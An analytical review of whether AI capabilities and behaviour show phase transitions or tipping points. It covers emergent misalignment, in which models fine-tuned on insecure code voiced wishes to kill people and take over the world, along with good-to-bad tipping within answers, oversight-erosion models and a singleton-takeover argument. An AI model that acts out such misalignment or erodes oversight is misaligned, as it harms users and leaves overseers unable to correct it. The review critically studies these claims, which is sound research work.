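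Grokking is a different kind of delayed learning. A network fits its training examples early but keeps failing on new ones, and much later its results on new examples suddenly improve. Baherwani and colleagues explain that training loss drops suddenly in the learning they studied, whereas in grokking it has already settled. Someone watching only the training loss would miss the improvement. Researchers discovered grokking in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets. Large language models usually haven't fitted their whole training text, but Du and colleagues suggest that the models may already have fitted some patterns in it, such as addition.

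Reviewers still disagree about how much of this amounts to emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during single training runs. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. The evidence above supports the review's position and contradicts both the claim that scoring creates all of the jumps and the claim that each ability switches on at a particular size.

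### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Iron loses its magnetism when heated to about 770°C. Physicists describe this change with an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases. For iron, the order parameter is the strength of its magnetisation. In a cluster of a few atoms, the magnetisation would fade over a wide range of temperatures. This range narrows as the piece gets larger, but the change would be perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large piece.

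*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, applies this standard to neural networks. It requires the change to sharpen as the network, the data or the amount of computation grows, so a steep curve alone isn't enough. The book adds that the order parameter should be connected to the mechanism and shouldn't be the test score itself, because a transition in the score may be a property of the test.

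This makes "a phase transition in model size" an odd claim, because size would have to correspond to both the temperature and the amount of iron. A proper test would vary something else, such as the length of training, and check whether the change gets sharper in larger models. Wei and colleagues' charts can't show this. Du and colleagues varied loss and size separately, and models of different sizes fell on the same curve. The corner at a loss of 2.2 therefore didn't sharpen with size, which counts against a phase transition in the physical sense.

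Scaling charts can't show hysteresis either. Developers normally train each size separately, so the charts don't show whether a model that gained an ability as it grew would keep it if it were shrunk again. An ability that appears at 13 billion parameters is therefore evidence of a steep response to size, but not of a fold.

Several papers apply the physics of phase transitions more literally. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) claims that models gain new capabilities above a critical size of about 7 billion parameters. A single critical size is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-3 learned short sums at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion, or with the gradual rise in Zhao and colleagues' success rates. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures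 of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary. This answers the scoring objection well, but calling the breaks a phase transition would also require evidence that they sharpen as models grow.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) compares eight model sizes. Its order parameter is an exponent that describes how the largest bursts of change during training grow with network size. The exponent rises from below 1 to above 1 when the networks start to generalise. But calculating it requires combining results from different sizes, so the exponent alone can't show whether the change is sharper in larger networks.

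Baherwani and colleagues probably come closest to the standard. In one of their artificial tasks, learning went from smooth to abrupt as the sequences got longer. The attention patterns could serve as an order parameter, since they are part of the mechanism. When the researchers biased attention towards the right pattern, the long delay before learning almost disappeared. However, this wasn't a clean test, because they scaled up the task rather than the model, and longer sequences also meant fewer examples in each training batch.

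### Smooth averages and dangerous skills

Given the later evidence, Schaeffer was too optimistic in thinking that his paper could perhaps end the worry about larger models gaining unpredictable abilities, a view reported by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Baherwani and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier work in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly, and their sum looks like a smooth curve. If a model learned 10,000 equally important skills at different times, each one would add only 0.01% of the total improvement. Even with a perfect forecast of the average, we wouldn't know when the model will learn to find security flaws in software.

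Finding a smoother score doesn't fully solve this problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run at all. Researchers may also learn which smooth measure to use only after they have seen a jump.

An abrupt gain on a test can also come long after the ability became useful. The model that gets 80% of tokens right completes only about 1% of the 20-token answers, but if its attempts are independent, it has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone who can easily check the results, by running a program to see if it works, can already use this model. The strict score is a better guide to whether a model could carry out a break-in where the first mistake alerts the defenders.

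According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can also unlock abilities that smaller models have but can't otherwise use. Safety tests that allow one attempt and no fine-tuning could therefore miss a dangerous ability that a determined user could bring out.

In other cases, a real jump in one skill has no visible effect on a task because the task requires several skills. Suppose an attack takes five skills, and a model learns each one suddenly, at a different time. After the first four jumps, the model still couldn't carry out the attack, even if its scores on tests of those skills had risen dramatically. The fifth jump would make the attack possible, even if it looked the least impressive.

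## Can the behaviour of a single model tip?

A model can suddenly gain an ability without starting to misuse it. For its behaviour to tip, a small push would have to move it from acceptable to harmful conduct, and self-reinforcing feedback would then have to keep it there. Researchers have looked for this during training, within a single answer and in long conversations. Training changes a model's parameters, while during an answer or a conversation the parameters stay fixed and only the text grows. Reversing a shift therefore means changing the parameters in the first case and the text in the other two.

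### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although its training data contained no such statements. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), it didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they drew interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

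Two other studies from 2025 looked for a phase transition in this process. Turner and colleagues trained a minimal add-on that changes a model along a single internal direction. They found that models learned the misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites this result when it calls such transitions established. Arnold and Lörch split the change in behaviour into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A sharp change in how a model writes is therefore a poor guide to when it becomes misaligned.

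Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B did so with only one.

In one 40-step DeepSeek run, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, and then rose sharply. Misalignment was measured as an average of scores from 0 to 10, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the sharp rise, but each run had only about eight saved copies, too few to tell how abrupt it was. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. "Safe" here means no statistically significant difference from the secure-code version, and even steady worsening would cross that line at some step.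 Training on reckless medical advice instead of code made all 12 models misaligned, and much earlier relative to learning the task.

None of this shows that the misalignment sustains itself, because the bad data keep pushing the model towards it at every step. If training stops at step 8, the model stays aligned. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment came back under prolonged training even when researchers had constrained internal features linked to it. This also looks more like continued pressure from the data than a single switch.

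Another result resembles tipping by speed. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. But smaller steps also change the model less in total unless training runs for longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slower change or the smaller total change reduced the misalignment.

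### Does retraining reverse it?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They regularly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

Rao and colleagues found that a model retrained on safe answers appeared to resist becoming misaligned again, but they concluded that a difference in answer length largely explained this result. Five steps of safe training, or 40 examples, removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. This resistance would have been a reassuring form of hysteresis, in which recovery makes the model harder to corrupt. However, the safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths were matched, risky advice misaligned the model again.

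They also looked for the transition that Turner and colleagues had reported, by checking whether the add-on's parameters kept moving in the same direction or turned sharply. The parameters turned at about step 200 of the first round, but misaligned answers didn't rise at the same time, and the turn didn't recur in later rounds. This test used one model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't refute Turner's findings, which covered several model families. But the transition isn't established, because another team couldn't reproduce it.

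The retraining shows that this kind of misalignment isn't an absorbing state, but not whether there is hysteresis, because Rao and colleagues switched from entirely risky to entirely safe data. A proper test would raise the share of risky data gradually until the model became misaligned, then lower it just as gradually to see whether the model recovered at the same share.

*Follow the Gradient* describes a 2026 finding that broad misalignment is a more stable solution to the narrow training task than narrow misbehaviour, and fits the training data better. This might suggest an attractor, and would help explain why training on bad code ends in broad misalignment. It doesn't show whether the model would stay misaligned once the data changed.

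### A formula for the switch within one answer

The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo have a more literal theory of tipping. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they derived a formula for the step at which a model's output switches from good to bad. They started with a single simplified attention head.

Let the vectors P, G and B represent the prompt, good output and bad output. The dot product of two vectors, such as G·B, is larger when they are longer or point in more similar directions. At each step, the head takes a weighted average of all the items in the text so far. Each item's weight grows exponentially with the dot product between it and the latest item. The head then produces whichever of G and B has the larger dot product with the average.

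If the prompt contains no G or B, the average after n good outputs is proportional to

$$e^{P\cdot G}\,P + n\,e^{G\cdot G}\,G$$

The switch comes when G and B have equal dot products with this average, which gives

$$n^* = \frac{P\cdot(G-B)}{G\cdot(B-G)}\;e^{P\cdot G-G\cdot G}$$

The numerator is how strongly the prompt favours good output. The denominator is how much each good output adds to the pull towards bad output. It is positive only if G·B is greater than G·G, which is possible because B can be a longer vector than G. The prompt's share of the average shrinks as the answer gets longer, until the pull towards B is stronger than the pull towards G.

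For example, suppose P·G = 2, P·B = 1, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.1. Then n* is about 27.2, so the head produces 28 good outputs before the first bad one. If P·G rises to 3, it produces 148 good outputs first. If G·B is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the head never switches to bad outputs.

This is fairly close to tipping at a fold. The length of the answer acts as the slowly changing condition, one more word causes the switch, and bad output then makes further bad output more likely. Johnson and Huo call the good state metastable and the bad state a stable attractor. However, the same mathematics with the inequalities reversed allows a switch from bad to good. A user can also reset n to zero by starting a new chat.

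### How well does the formula describe real models?

The 2025 paper compared the formula only with a numerical calculation of the same attention head, which checks the algebra but not whether real models behave this way. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) then tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. It located the basins by averaging each model's internal states for six good phrases and six bad ones, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". The prompts asked about the shape of the Earth, the dangers of vaccines and whether it is fun to hurt people.

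The formula matched 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing an immediate switch would have matched 13. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 of 21. These totals count only whether the switch was immediate or delayed, not whether the formula predicted the right step.

The comparison is also partly circular. The formula predicts an immediate switch if, after one generated token, the model's internal state has a larger dot product with the bad phrases than with the good ones. Johnson and Huo's main measure of whether an immediate switch occurred uses the same condition.

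Their check on the meaning of the output is more independent. A language model and human readers classified 704 generated sentences, and the result agreed with the internal measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". But "bad" included not just harmful sentences but also incorrect, off-topic and garbled ones, which a model as weak as GPT-2 often produces without any special mechanism.

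A single head also leaves out most of a real model. GPT-2, the smallest model tested, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Johnson and Huo put their example vectors through a full transformer layer with 50 sets of random weights, and the switch came at step 5.1 on average instead of step 4. This suggests that the mechanism can still work with the extra components, but the weights were small random variations on the simplified head and did not come from training.

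*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the derivation to many layers and acknowledges that the one-head model involves "massive over-simplifications". Its many-layer formula still assumes one head per layer and leaves out word order and the processing between attention steps. In this formula, extra layers delay the switch because they preserve more of the prompt. When Huo and Johnson removed everything except attention from GPT-2, its output still fell into repetition. So attention alone can produce a switch, but this doesn't show that it causes the harmful answers people get from commercial chatbots.

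Stanford researchers collected the largest dataset, which contains chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies. The strongest predictor of a harmful reply was the share of earlier content that was harmful, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (1 would mean no association). The odds ratio was 2.7 for a harmful user message just before the reply, and close to 1 for conversation length.

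This order could arise without feedback, although they argue that only a theory like theirs predicts it. If each reply had a fixed 50% chance of being harmful in some conversations and a fixed 5% chance in others, the share of earlier harmful content would still be a strong predictor, because it would indicate which kind of conversation this is, and length wouldn't matter. Harmful replies also cluster within conversations more than fixed probabilities would produce. Feedback or a change of subject could explain this clustering.

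### When copies of a model talk to each other

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on testing the model, described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols, with a drastically reduced vocabulary. This may happen because each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, so a small bias builds up over many turns.

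Other models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the progression into six phases and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there.

Ko and Geiping had copies of language models debate controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart. Every model's final replies on different topics were closer to each other than to those of the most similar other model. The pattern remained when the copies had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds. They subtracted the average for each topic, so the results show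 differences between models but don't show that the topic stopped mattering.

The end states were also less unusual than spiritual bliss. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and Grok 4.1 stayed the most argumentative. Where a conversation settles probably depends on the setting as well as the model.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes a way to measure an attractor's position and strength. Researchers pass text repeatedly through a model and plot some property of the final text against its starting value. Suppose texts that start at 0.2 on some scale end at 0.35, and texts that start at 0.8 end at 0.5. The line through these points has a slope of 0.25. It predicts that a text starting at 0.4 would also end at 0.4, so the attractor is at 0.4. Its strength is 1 minus the slope, or 0.75. This is better evidence of an attractor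 than finding that similar starting texts repeatedly end in the same place. But a straight line with a slope below 1 has only one resting point, so the method can't detect a second basin or a boundary between basins, which tipping would require.

Ko and Geiping's main experiments didn't test whether conversations return to their usual end state after a disturbance. They did pair different models, but that is a lasting disturbance. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, measured along the line between them, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Testing for a return would require separating the pair afterwards and letting each model continue with a copy of itself.

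An even simpler test would be to interrupt a blissful conversation with a question about tax law, then let the copies continue on their own and see whether they return to bliss. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the earlier transcript deleted, since the models might return only because they can still read what they wrote. They could then use stronger interruptions to measure how large the basin is.

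### From one model to society

The best candidates for attractors in a model's behaviour come from conversations between copies of it, and fine-tuning can make some models much worse in a few steps. Both findings matter to anyone who trains a model or leaves it to run unattended. But losing control of one system is different from society losing control of AI. A developer can replace a misaligned model with an earlier copy, and a user can close a chat. For society, the state variable would have to be something like people's control over the AI systems they depend on, and no experiment on a single model measures that.

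A bad update to a widely used model could still be a large shock, because every copy would change at once. Whether the same change in behaviour leads to tipping depends on the institutions that use the model. If hospitals and banks can go back to the previous version or work without AI for a week, they recover, though the damage may be serious. If they no longer have the staff to do so, the same update could leave them stuck with a system they can't correct.

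## Could reliance on AI pass a point of no return?

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI through a feedback loop. People delegate tasks to an AI system because it does them well. They practise less, so their own skills decay, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate more. But a loop like this doesn't always have a point of no return. Delegation might settle at a moderate level, or people might recover their skills quickly once they start practising again.

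### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the loop with two equations. H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone delegates equally, the equations are

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

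The first equation balances learning against forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they forget faster the more they delegate. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on and when they are close to mastery. The small constant ε, usually 0.01, lets them relearn a skill they have lost completely.

In the second equation, K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. Delegation grows when the AI is better than people, and social pressure (δ) increases it further. The factor D(1 − D) keeps D between 0 and 1 and prevents delegation from changing once everyone delegates everything.

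When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states: an autonomous one, in which people are fully capable and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), and a dependent one, in which they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through an unstable equilibrium. As AI improves, this equilibrium moves towards the autonomous state, so a smaller shock would push an autonomous society over the boundary. If α = β and γ = δ, for example, the equilibrium moves from about H = 0.72 and D = 0.22 when K = 0.5 to about H = 0.92 and D = 0.07 when K = 0.85.

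Park and colleagues claim that there is a critical threshold at K ≈ 0.85, beyond which human capability collapses abruptly.

### Where the threshold comes from

In the equations themselves, the autonomous state remains stable until K = 1. Near that state, D grows at the rate γ(K − 1). When K is below 1, this rate is negative and a little delegation dies away, because fully skilled people still outperform the AI. At K = 1, the unstable balance point reaches the autonomous state and the two exchange stability, rather than both vanishing as they would in a fold.

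The 0.85 figure comes from a simulation of 100 people with random fluctuations. Park and colleagues ran it 50 times for each of 50 values of K and averaged people's capability at the end of each run. The average was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They define the threshold as the point where this curve is steepest. But a smooth S-curve also has a steepest point, so a threshold defined this way isn't evidence of tipping.

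The paper explains the early fall as noise-induced tipping. Noise may contribute, but the starting point matters too. Everyone in the simulation starts near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1. With the equal rates in the example above, this point is already on the dependent side of the boundary at K = 0.85, so people would slide into dependence even without noise. If they started with more skill, the threshold would probably be higher.

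In the model, the dependent state is stable at every level of AI capability, so making the AI worse never brings people back. Even if K fell to 0 and the AI could do nothing, social pressure would keep everyone delegating. Park and colleagues didn't observe this anywhere. It follows from the equations they chose, which let nobody learn or change their mind at full delegation.

They also call the dependent state nearly absorbing, and write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equations don't support this. If people stop using AI altogether, D = 0 and the first equation becomes

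$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)$$

The right side is positive whenever H is below 1, so capability always recovers. With the paper's values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it rises from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 time units. The supplement gives a figure of about 2,000, which does not account for learning speeding up as skill returns, while a sensitivity test in the paper gives 78. If skills also decay at a rate of 0.05, people who delegate everything fall from full capability to 1% in about 92 units, roughly the time it takes to recover from 0 to 0.5.

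Recovery could still be too slow to help in a crisis, and it would be harder for an institution that had lost its teachers and manuals. A lower ε would represent that loss. In the sensitivity test, raising ε to 0.25 shortens recovery to 28 units.

### What the deskilling studies measured

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues took one result from each of four fields and converted it into a decay rate:

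$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{\text{time}}$$

Bastani and colleagues reported that students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students on a later exam without it. According to Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, and GPT-4 had raised scores by about 48% during practice. With four sessions of use, the formula gives a decay rate of 0.047 per session.

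In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower. This gives a decay rate of 0.02 per week.

The other two conversions are much weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot found a correlation of −0.68 between the use of satellite navigation and spatial memory over three years, which Park and colleagues turned into a decline of about 30%. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not how much either one declines. Casner and Schooler reported that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, which Park and colleagues treated as a 38% loss of capability. But a small loss can cause many failures. Suppose pilots' scores are normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10,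 and the pass mark is 80. About 2% fail at first, and 38% fail once the average has dropped to 83, a loss of only 17%.

The studies of students and doctors are good reasons to take deskilling seriously, but they don't test whether there is a point of no return. Some decay rate will fit any decline between two dates, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of estimate has zero degrees of freedom. They also say that students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers "recovered fully". But according to Jolakoski and colleagues, those students had no significant deficit to recover from, so their results aren't evidence about recovery.

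### What the school tests can show

The paper's main empirical test uses mathematics scores from 2003 to 2022 from PISA, the OECD's international school tests. The model has three parameters and explains about 95% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. Two alternatives fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 parameters, so the model scores better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

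However, Park and colleagues used the share of people with internet access in place of D. Being online is very different from delegating mathematics to AI, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. They also took D from the data instead of letting the second equation produce it, so the fit doesn't test whether declining skill leads people to delegate more.

Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) shows why this omission matters. In their similar model, a person who always delegates the same share of tasks has only one stable skill level. A second stable state appears only when people adjust how much they delegate according to how well they and the AI perform. Park and colleagues' first equation likewise has only one stable value of H for any fixed D between 0 and 1, so the half of their model that they tested against PISA scores can't tip by itself.

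Park and colleagues also estimated K for current AI. They divided AI scores on four tests by those of human experts, capped each ratio at 1 and averaged them. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so by this measure AI passed the claimed threshold more than three years ago, though a stricter reading of its bar exam result lowers the average to 0.83. This doesn't refute the model, because skills may take years to decay. But GPT-4's ratio on the medical licensing exam was already 1.00, and at K = 1 even the equations without noise have no stable autonomous state. Doctors remain independent, more likely because the exam tests only a small part of their work than because their skills are slow to decay.

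Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

### Which assumptions create a second stable state?

Huang and Vishnoi found that their model has two stable states, skilled and dependent, at every level of AI skill between 0 and 1. Better AI moves the boundary between these states but doesn't remove the skilled one. With the default settings, a person exactly as skilled as the AI becomes dependent if she delegates more than 33% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, or more than 11% to an AI with a skill of 0.8.

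When Huang and Vishnoi changed the model so that people could learn from the AI's work, the low-skill state became less severe, because even someone who delegated everything kept some skill. The model still had two stable states.

Forces that discourage delegation can remove the second state. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), one such force is that work made with the same AI tools becomes more alike and therefore less valuable. In the paper's main example, the payoff from working unaided equals a person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. The payoff from using AI is b − 0.25x, where b is the basic benefit of AI and x is the share of people who use it. People tend to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally switch at random.

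This model has a fold and hysteresis. As b rises slowly, most people keep working unaided until b reaches about 0.925, when most switch to AI and lose their skills. They don't switch back until b falls to about 0.325. But if the penalty for similar work rises from 0.25 to more than 0.98, each value of b has only one stable state. Frigerio and colleagues conclude that skill loss causes lock-in only if it outweighs the disadvantage of everyone using the same tools.

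The gap between the two thresholds also depends on how often people change their minds about using AI. The figures above assume that those who work unaided are no more skilled than average. If people stick with their choice long enough for their skills to adjust, those who avoid AI stay skilled and have less reason to switch. When skills change about as fast as people's choices, the gap shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. When skills change about three times as fast as their choices, it disappears. There is then less lock-in, but society may become more unequal, divided into skilled workers and people who depend on AI.

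Jolakoski and colleagues obtain a fold from a different assumption. They model fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge), each of which supports the other. AI can strengthen or weaken that support. Its effect depends on its capability relative to the person's, so the effect can grow as the person's abilities decline.

If AI weakens only the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, a fold appears when the maximum effect is at least 1.23 times the original contribution. This is a very strong assumption, because it means that with a sufficiently capable AI, better reasoning would slow the growth of knowledge. If AI's effects are positive, the same model predicts that AI makes people more capable in both respects.

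Jolakoski and colleagues varied the size of these effects rather than estimating it from data. They chose the model's human parameters to reproduce an illustrative path of normal ageing, and say they know of no multi-year record of how people's thinking changes with sustained AI use. Past the fold, their model also has no stable state with a positive level of knowledge, so it can't describe where people would end up or what would bring them back.

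### When overseers fall behind

Oversight can have its own feedback, even if the overseers never delegate anything. Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, compare the range of AI behaviour that overseers can distinguish, C, with the range they need to cover, N. They measure both in bits, so one extra bit doubles the number of behaviours. If overseers who fall behind lose effectiveness at once, the equation simplifies to

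$$\frac{dC}{dt} = I - \mu C \quad (C \ge N), \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = I - (\mu + e)C \quad (C < N)$$

I is what investment adds each year, and μ is the ordinary rate of decay as staff leave and standards drift. The erosion rate, e, is an extra loss that begins when overseers can no longer cover everything they need to.

Suppose I = 1.2 bits a year, μ = 0.1 and e = 0.2. Oversight can settle at 12 bits without erosion or at 4 bits with it, and both states are stable if the need is 10. If the need rises above 12, oversight falls to 4 and doesn't recover until the need also drops to 4. Raising investment can restore oversight without lowering the need, but at a need of 10 this takes 3 bits a year, whereas 1 bit a year is enough to maintain oversight that is already good.

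The erosion term creates the fold. Without it, oversight would stay at 12 bits, and any shortfall would grow gradually and disappear as soon as the need fell back below 12 bits. Erosion is plausible, since overloaded reviewers might resign or start approving everything. However, Li and Lu support it by citing the finding that narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned, which concerns the AI rather than the people supervising it.

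An average of about 1.3 people formally reviewed each accepted code change in a sample of 60 changes from each of four large open-source projects. Trials of peer review at medical journals suggest that one reviewer catches 21–30% of errors. At those rates, it would take about 8 to 13 reviewers working independently to miss no more than 5% of errors.

Li and Lu calculate that the projects exceed the limit for stable oversight by a factor of 4.5 to 9.8, so the projects' code review should already have collapsed. It seems more likely that the calculation is wrong, because its error rates come from journal articles and it ignores automated tests. Li and Lu say that stable oversight above the limit would refute their criterion, and that nobody has verified any of their claims on a real system.

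They also assume that a given investment always produces the same amount of oversight. If better AI makes auditors more productive, oversight could keep up for longer, but they leave open whether it could keep up indefinitely.

### Could speed matter more than capability?

AI could improve too quickly for oversight to keep up, even if the final level of capability would have been manageable. In Li and Lu's model, the long-run investment oversight needs doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, because the need stops growing once AI can do every task within its scope. But a shortfall before then can trigger erosion.

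With the same numbers as before, imagine that overseers can cover only 8 bits so far and are still building towards 12, while the need rises steadily from 6 to 10. They will reach 10 bits after about seven years. If the need takes eight years to reach 10, oversight stays ahead and eventually settles at 12. If it takes six, the need overtakes oversight shortly before reaching 10, erosion begins and oversight falls to 4. This is tipping by speed, which wouldn't have happened if overseers had started at 12 bits.

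Something similar can happen to an individual in Huang and Vishnoi's model. If someone with a skill of 0.5 delegates 20% of her tasks to an AI whose skill is also 0.5, she is below the 33% limit, so she gradually becomes more skilled and delegates less. She remains independent if the AI improves to 0.8 after she has nearly mastered the work, but becomes dependent if it improves that much straight away.

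In both examples, the danger comes from AI improving while people are still building their skills or oversight. This suggests that beginners and new regulators are more vulnerable to fast progress than experts and established institutions. To find out whether real institutions are at risk, researchers would have to measure how quickly those institutions can build oversight and whether falling behind makes them worse at it.

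### How to test for a point of no return

The most direct experiment would randomly assign some people to use AI for several months, then withdraw it and measure how well they recover by repeatedly comparing their unaided work with a control group's. Researchers would also need to choose the test tasks, because people who do only the easy tasks unaided will look more skilled than they are. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend having people do randomly chosen tasks without AI throughout the experiment.

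How the speed of recovery changes over time would help to distinguish between the models. In Park and colleagues' equation, people who have lost nearly all of a skill recover slowly at first, then faster until they have regained about half of it. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, recovery is fastest at the beginning. After losses of around 20%, like those of the students and doctors, both models predict a recovery that slows down from the start, so losses this small can't distinguish between them.

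Full recovery after a forced withdrawal would show that dependence isn't an absorbing state, but it wouldn't rule out hysteresis. People might relearn a skill when they have no choice and still never give up AI voluntarily. To test for that, researchers could give one group a weak assistant throughout and another a strong assistant for a year, then switch the second group to the weak one and let everyone decide how much to use it. If the groups became similar again within the few months that relearning takes, there would be no sign of hysteresis. If the second group still delegated more and remained less skilled long afterwards under the same conditions, that would be good evidence of two stable states.

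Researchers could test oversight in code review by planting known errors in AI-written code and slowly increasing the amount each team has to review until the team misses most of them. They would then reduce the amount just as slowly. If the team catches errors again at the same workload where it began to miss them, it was only overloaded. If it recovers only at a much lower workload, its oversight has hysteresis, and hiring just enough reviewers to restore the old workload wouldn't repair it.

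## Is loss of control an attractor?

Loss of control could be an attractor, which draws society towards it, or an absorbing state, which society can't leave, and either could be true without the other. People who argue that humans will lose control of AI often conflate the two claims.

In the earlier example, an irreversible loss of control has a constant 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even with no pull toward it. In a second case, there is a strong pull but also a way out. Each year, a society in control has a 10% chance of losing it, and a society that has lost control has a 5% chance of regaining it. The chance of being out of control after a century is about 67%, close to the first case. After three centuries, the chance is still about 67% in the second case but has risen to about 95% in the first.

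Even an absorbing state isn't inevitable if the yearly chance of entering it keeps falling fast enough. If that chance starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, perhaps because institutions adapt, the total chance of ever entering the state is about 18%. But if the yearly chance stops falling after 20 years, the total over a century is about 34%.

### Would one AI end up in charge?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. According to the singleton attractor hypothesis, the world will end up with one dominant AI, whether it starts with many competing systems or with people in charge. The argument has four premises:

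1. Competition pushes companies and states to build more capable AI quickly and to let it make more decisions.
2. Rival AI systems improve at different speeds, so power shifts to the fastest improver.
3. The leader gains nothing from cooperating with weaker rivals, because it can acquire any skill they have.
4. If people control the leading AI, they rely on it more and more until they are only figureheads.

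The state variable here is the leading AI's share of total power. The second premise requires this share to grow, which we can check with the feedback equation for AI research. If two developers both follow that equation, the ratio of their software quality changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A_1}{A_2} = c\left(A_1^{L-B} - A_2^{L-B}\right)$$

The leader's proportional advantage grows if r is above 1, stays the same if r equals 1, and shrinks if r is below 1. With the averaged estimates of L = 1.40 and B = 1.01, a developer that starts 10% ahead is 1.9 times as good as its rival once the rival has improved 100-fold, and 7.3 times as good once the rival has improved 1,000-fold. A small lead could become decisive, but only if r stays above 1 throughout a very large improvement.

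This also assumes that developers don't learn from each other. The two laboratories in the earlier example do. If only the first improves at the start, its lead barely grows afterwards, because both gain almost equal amounts even as their progress accelerates.

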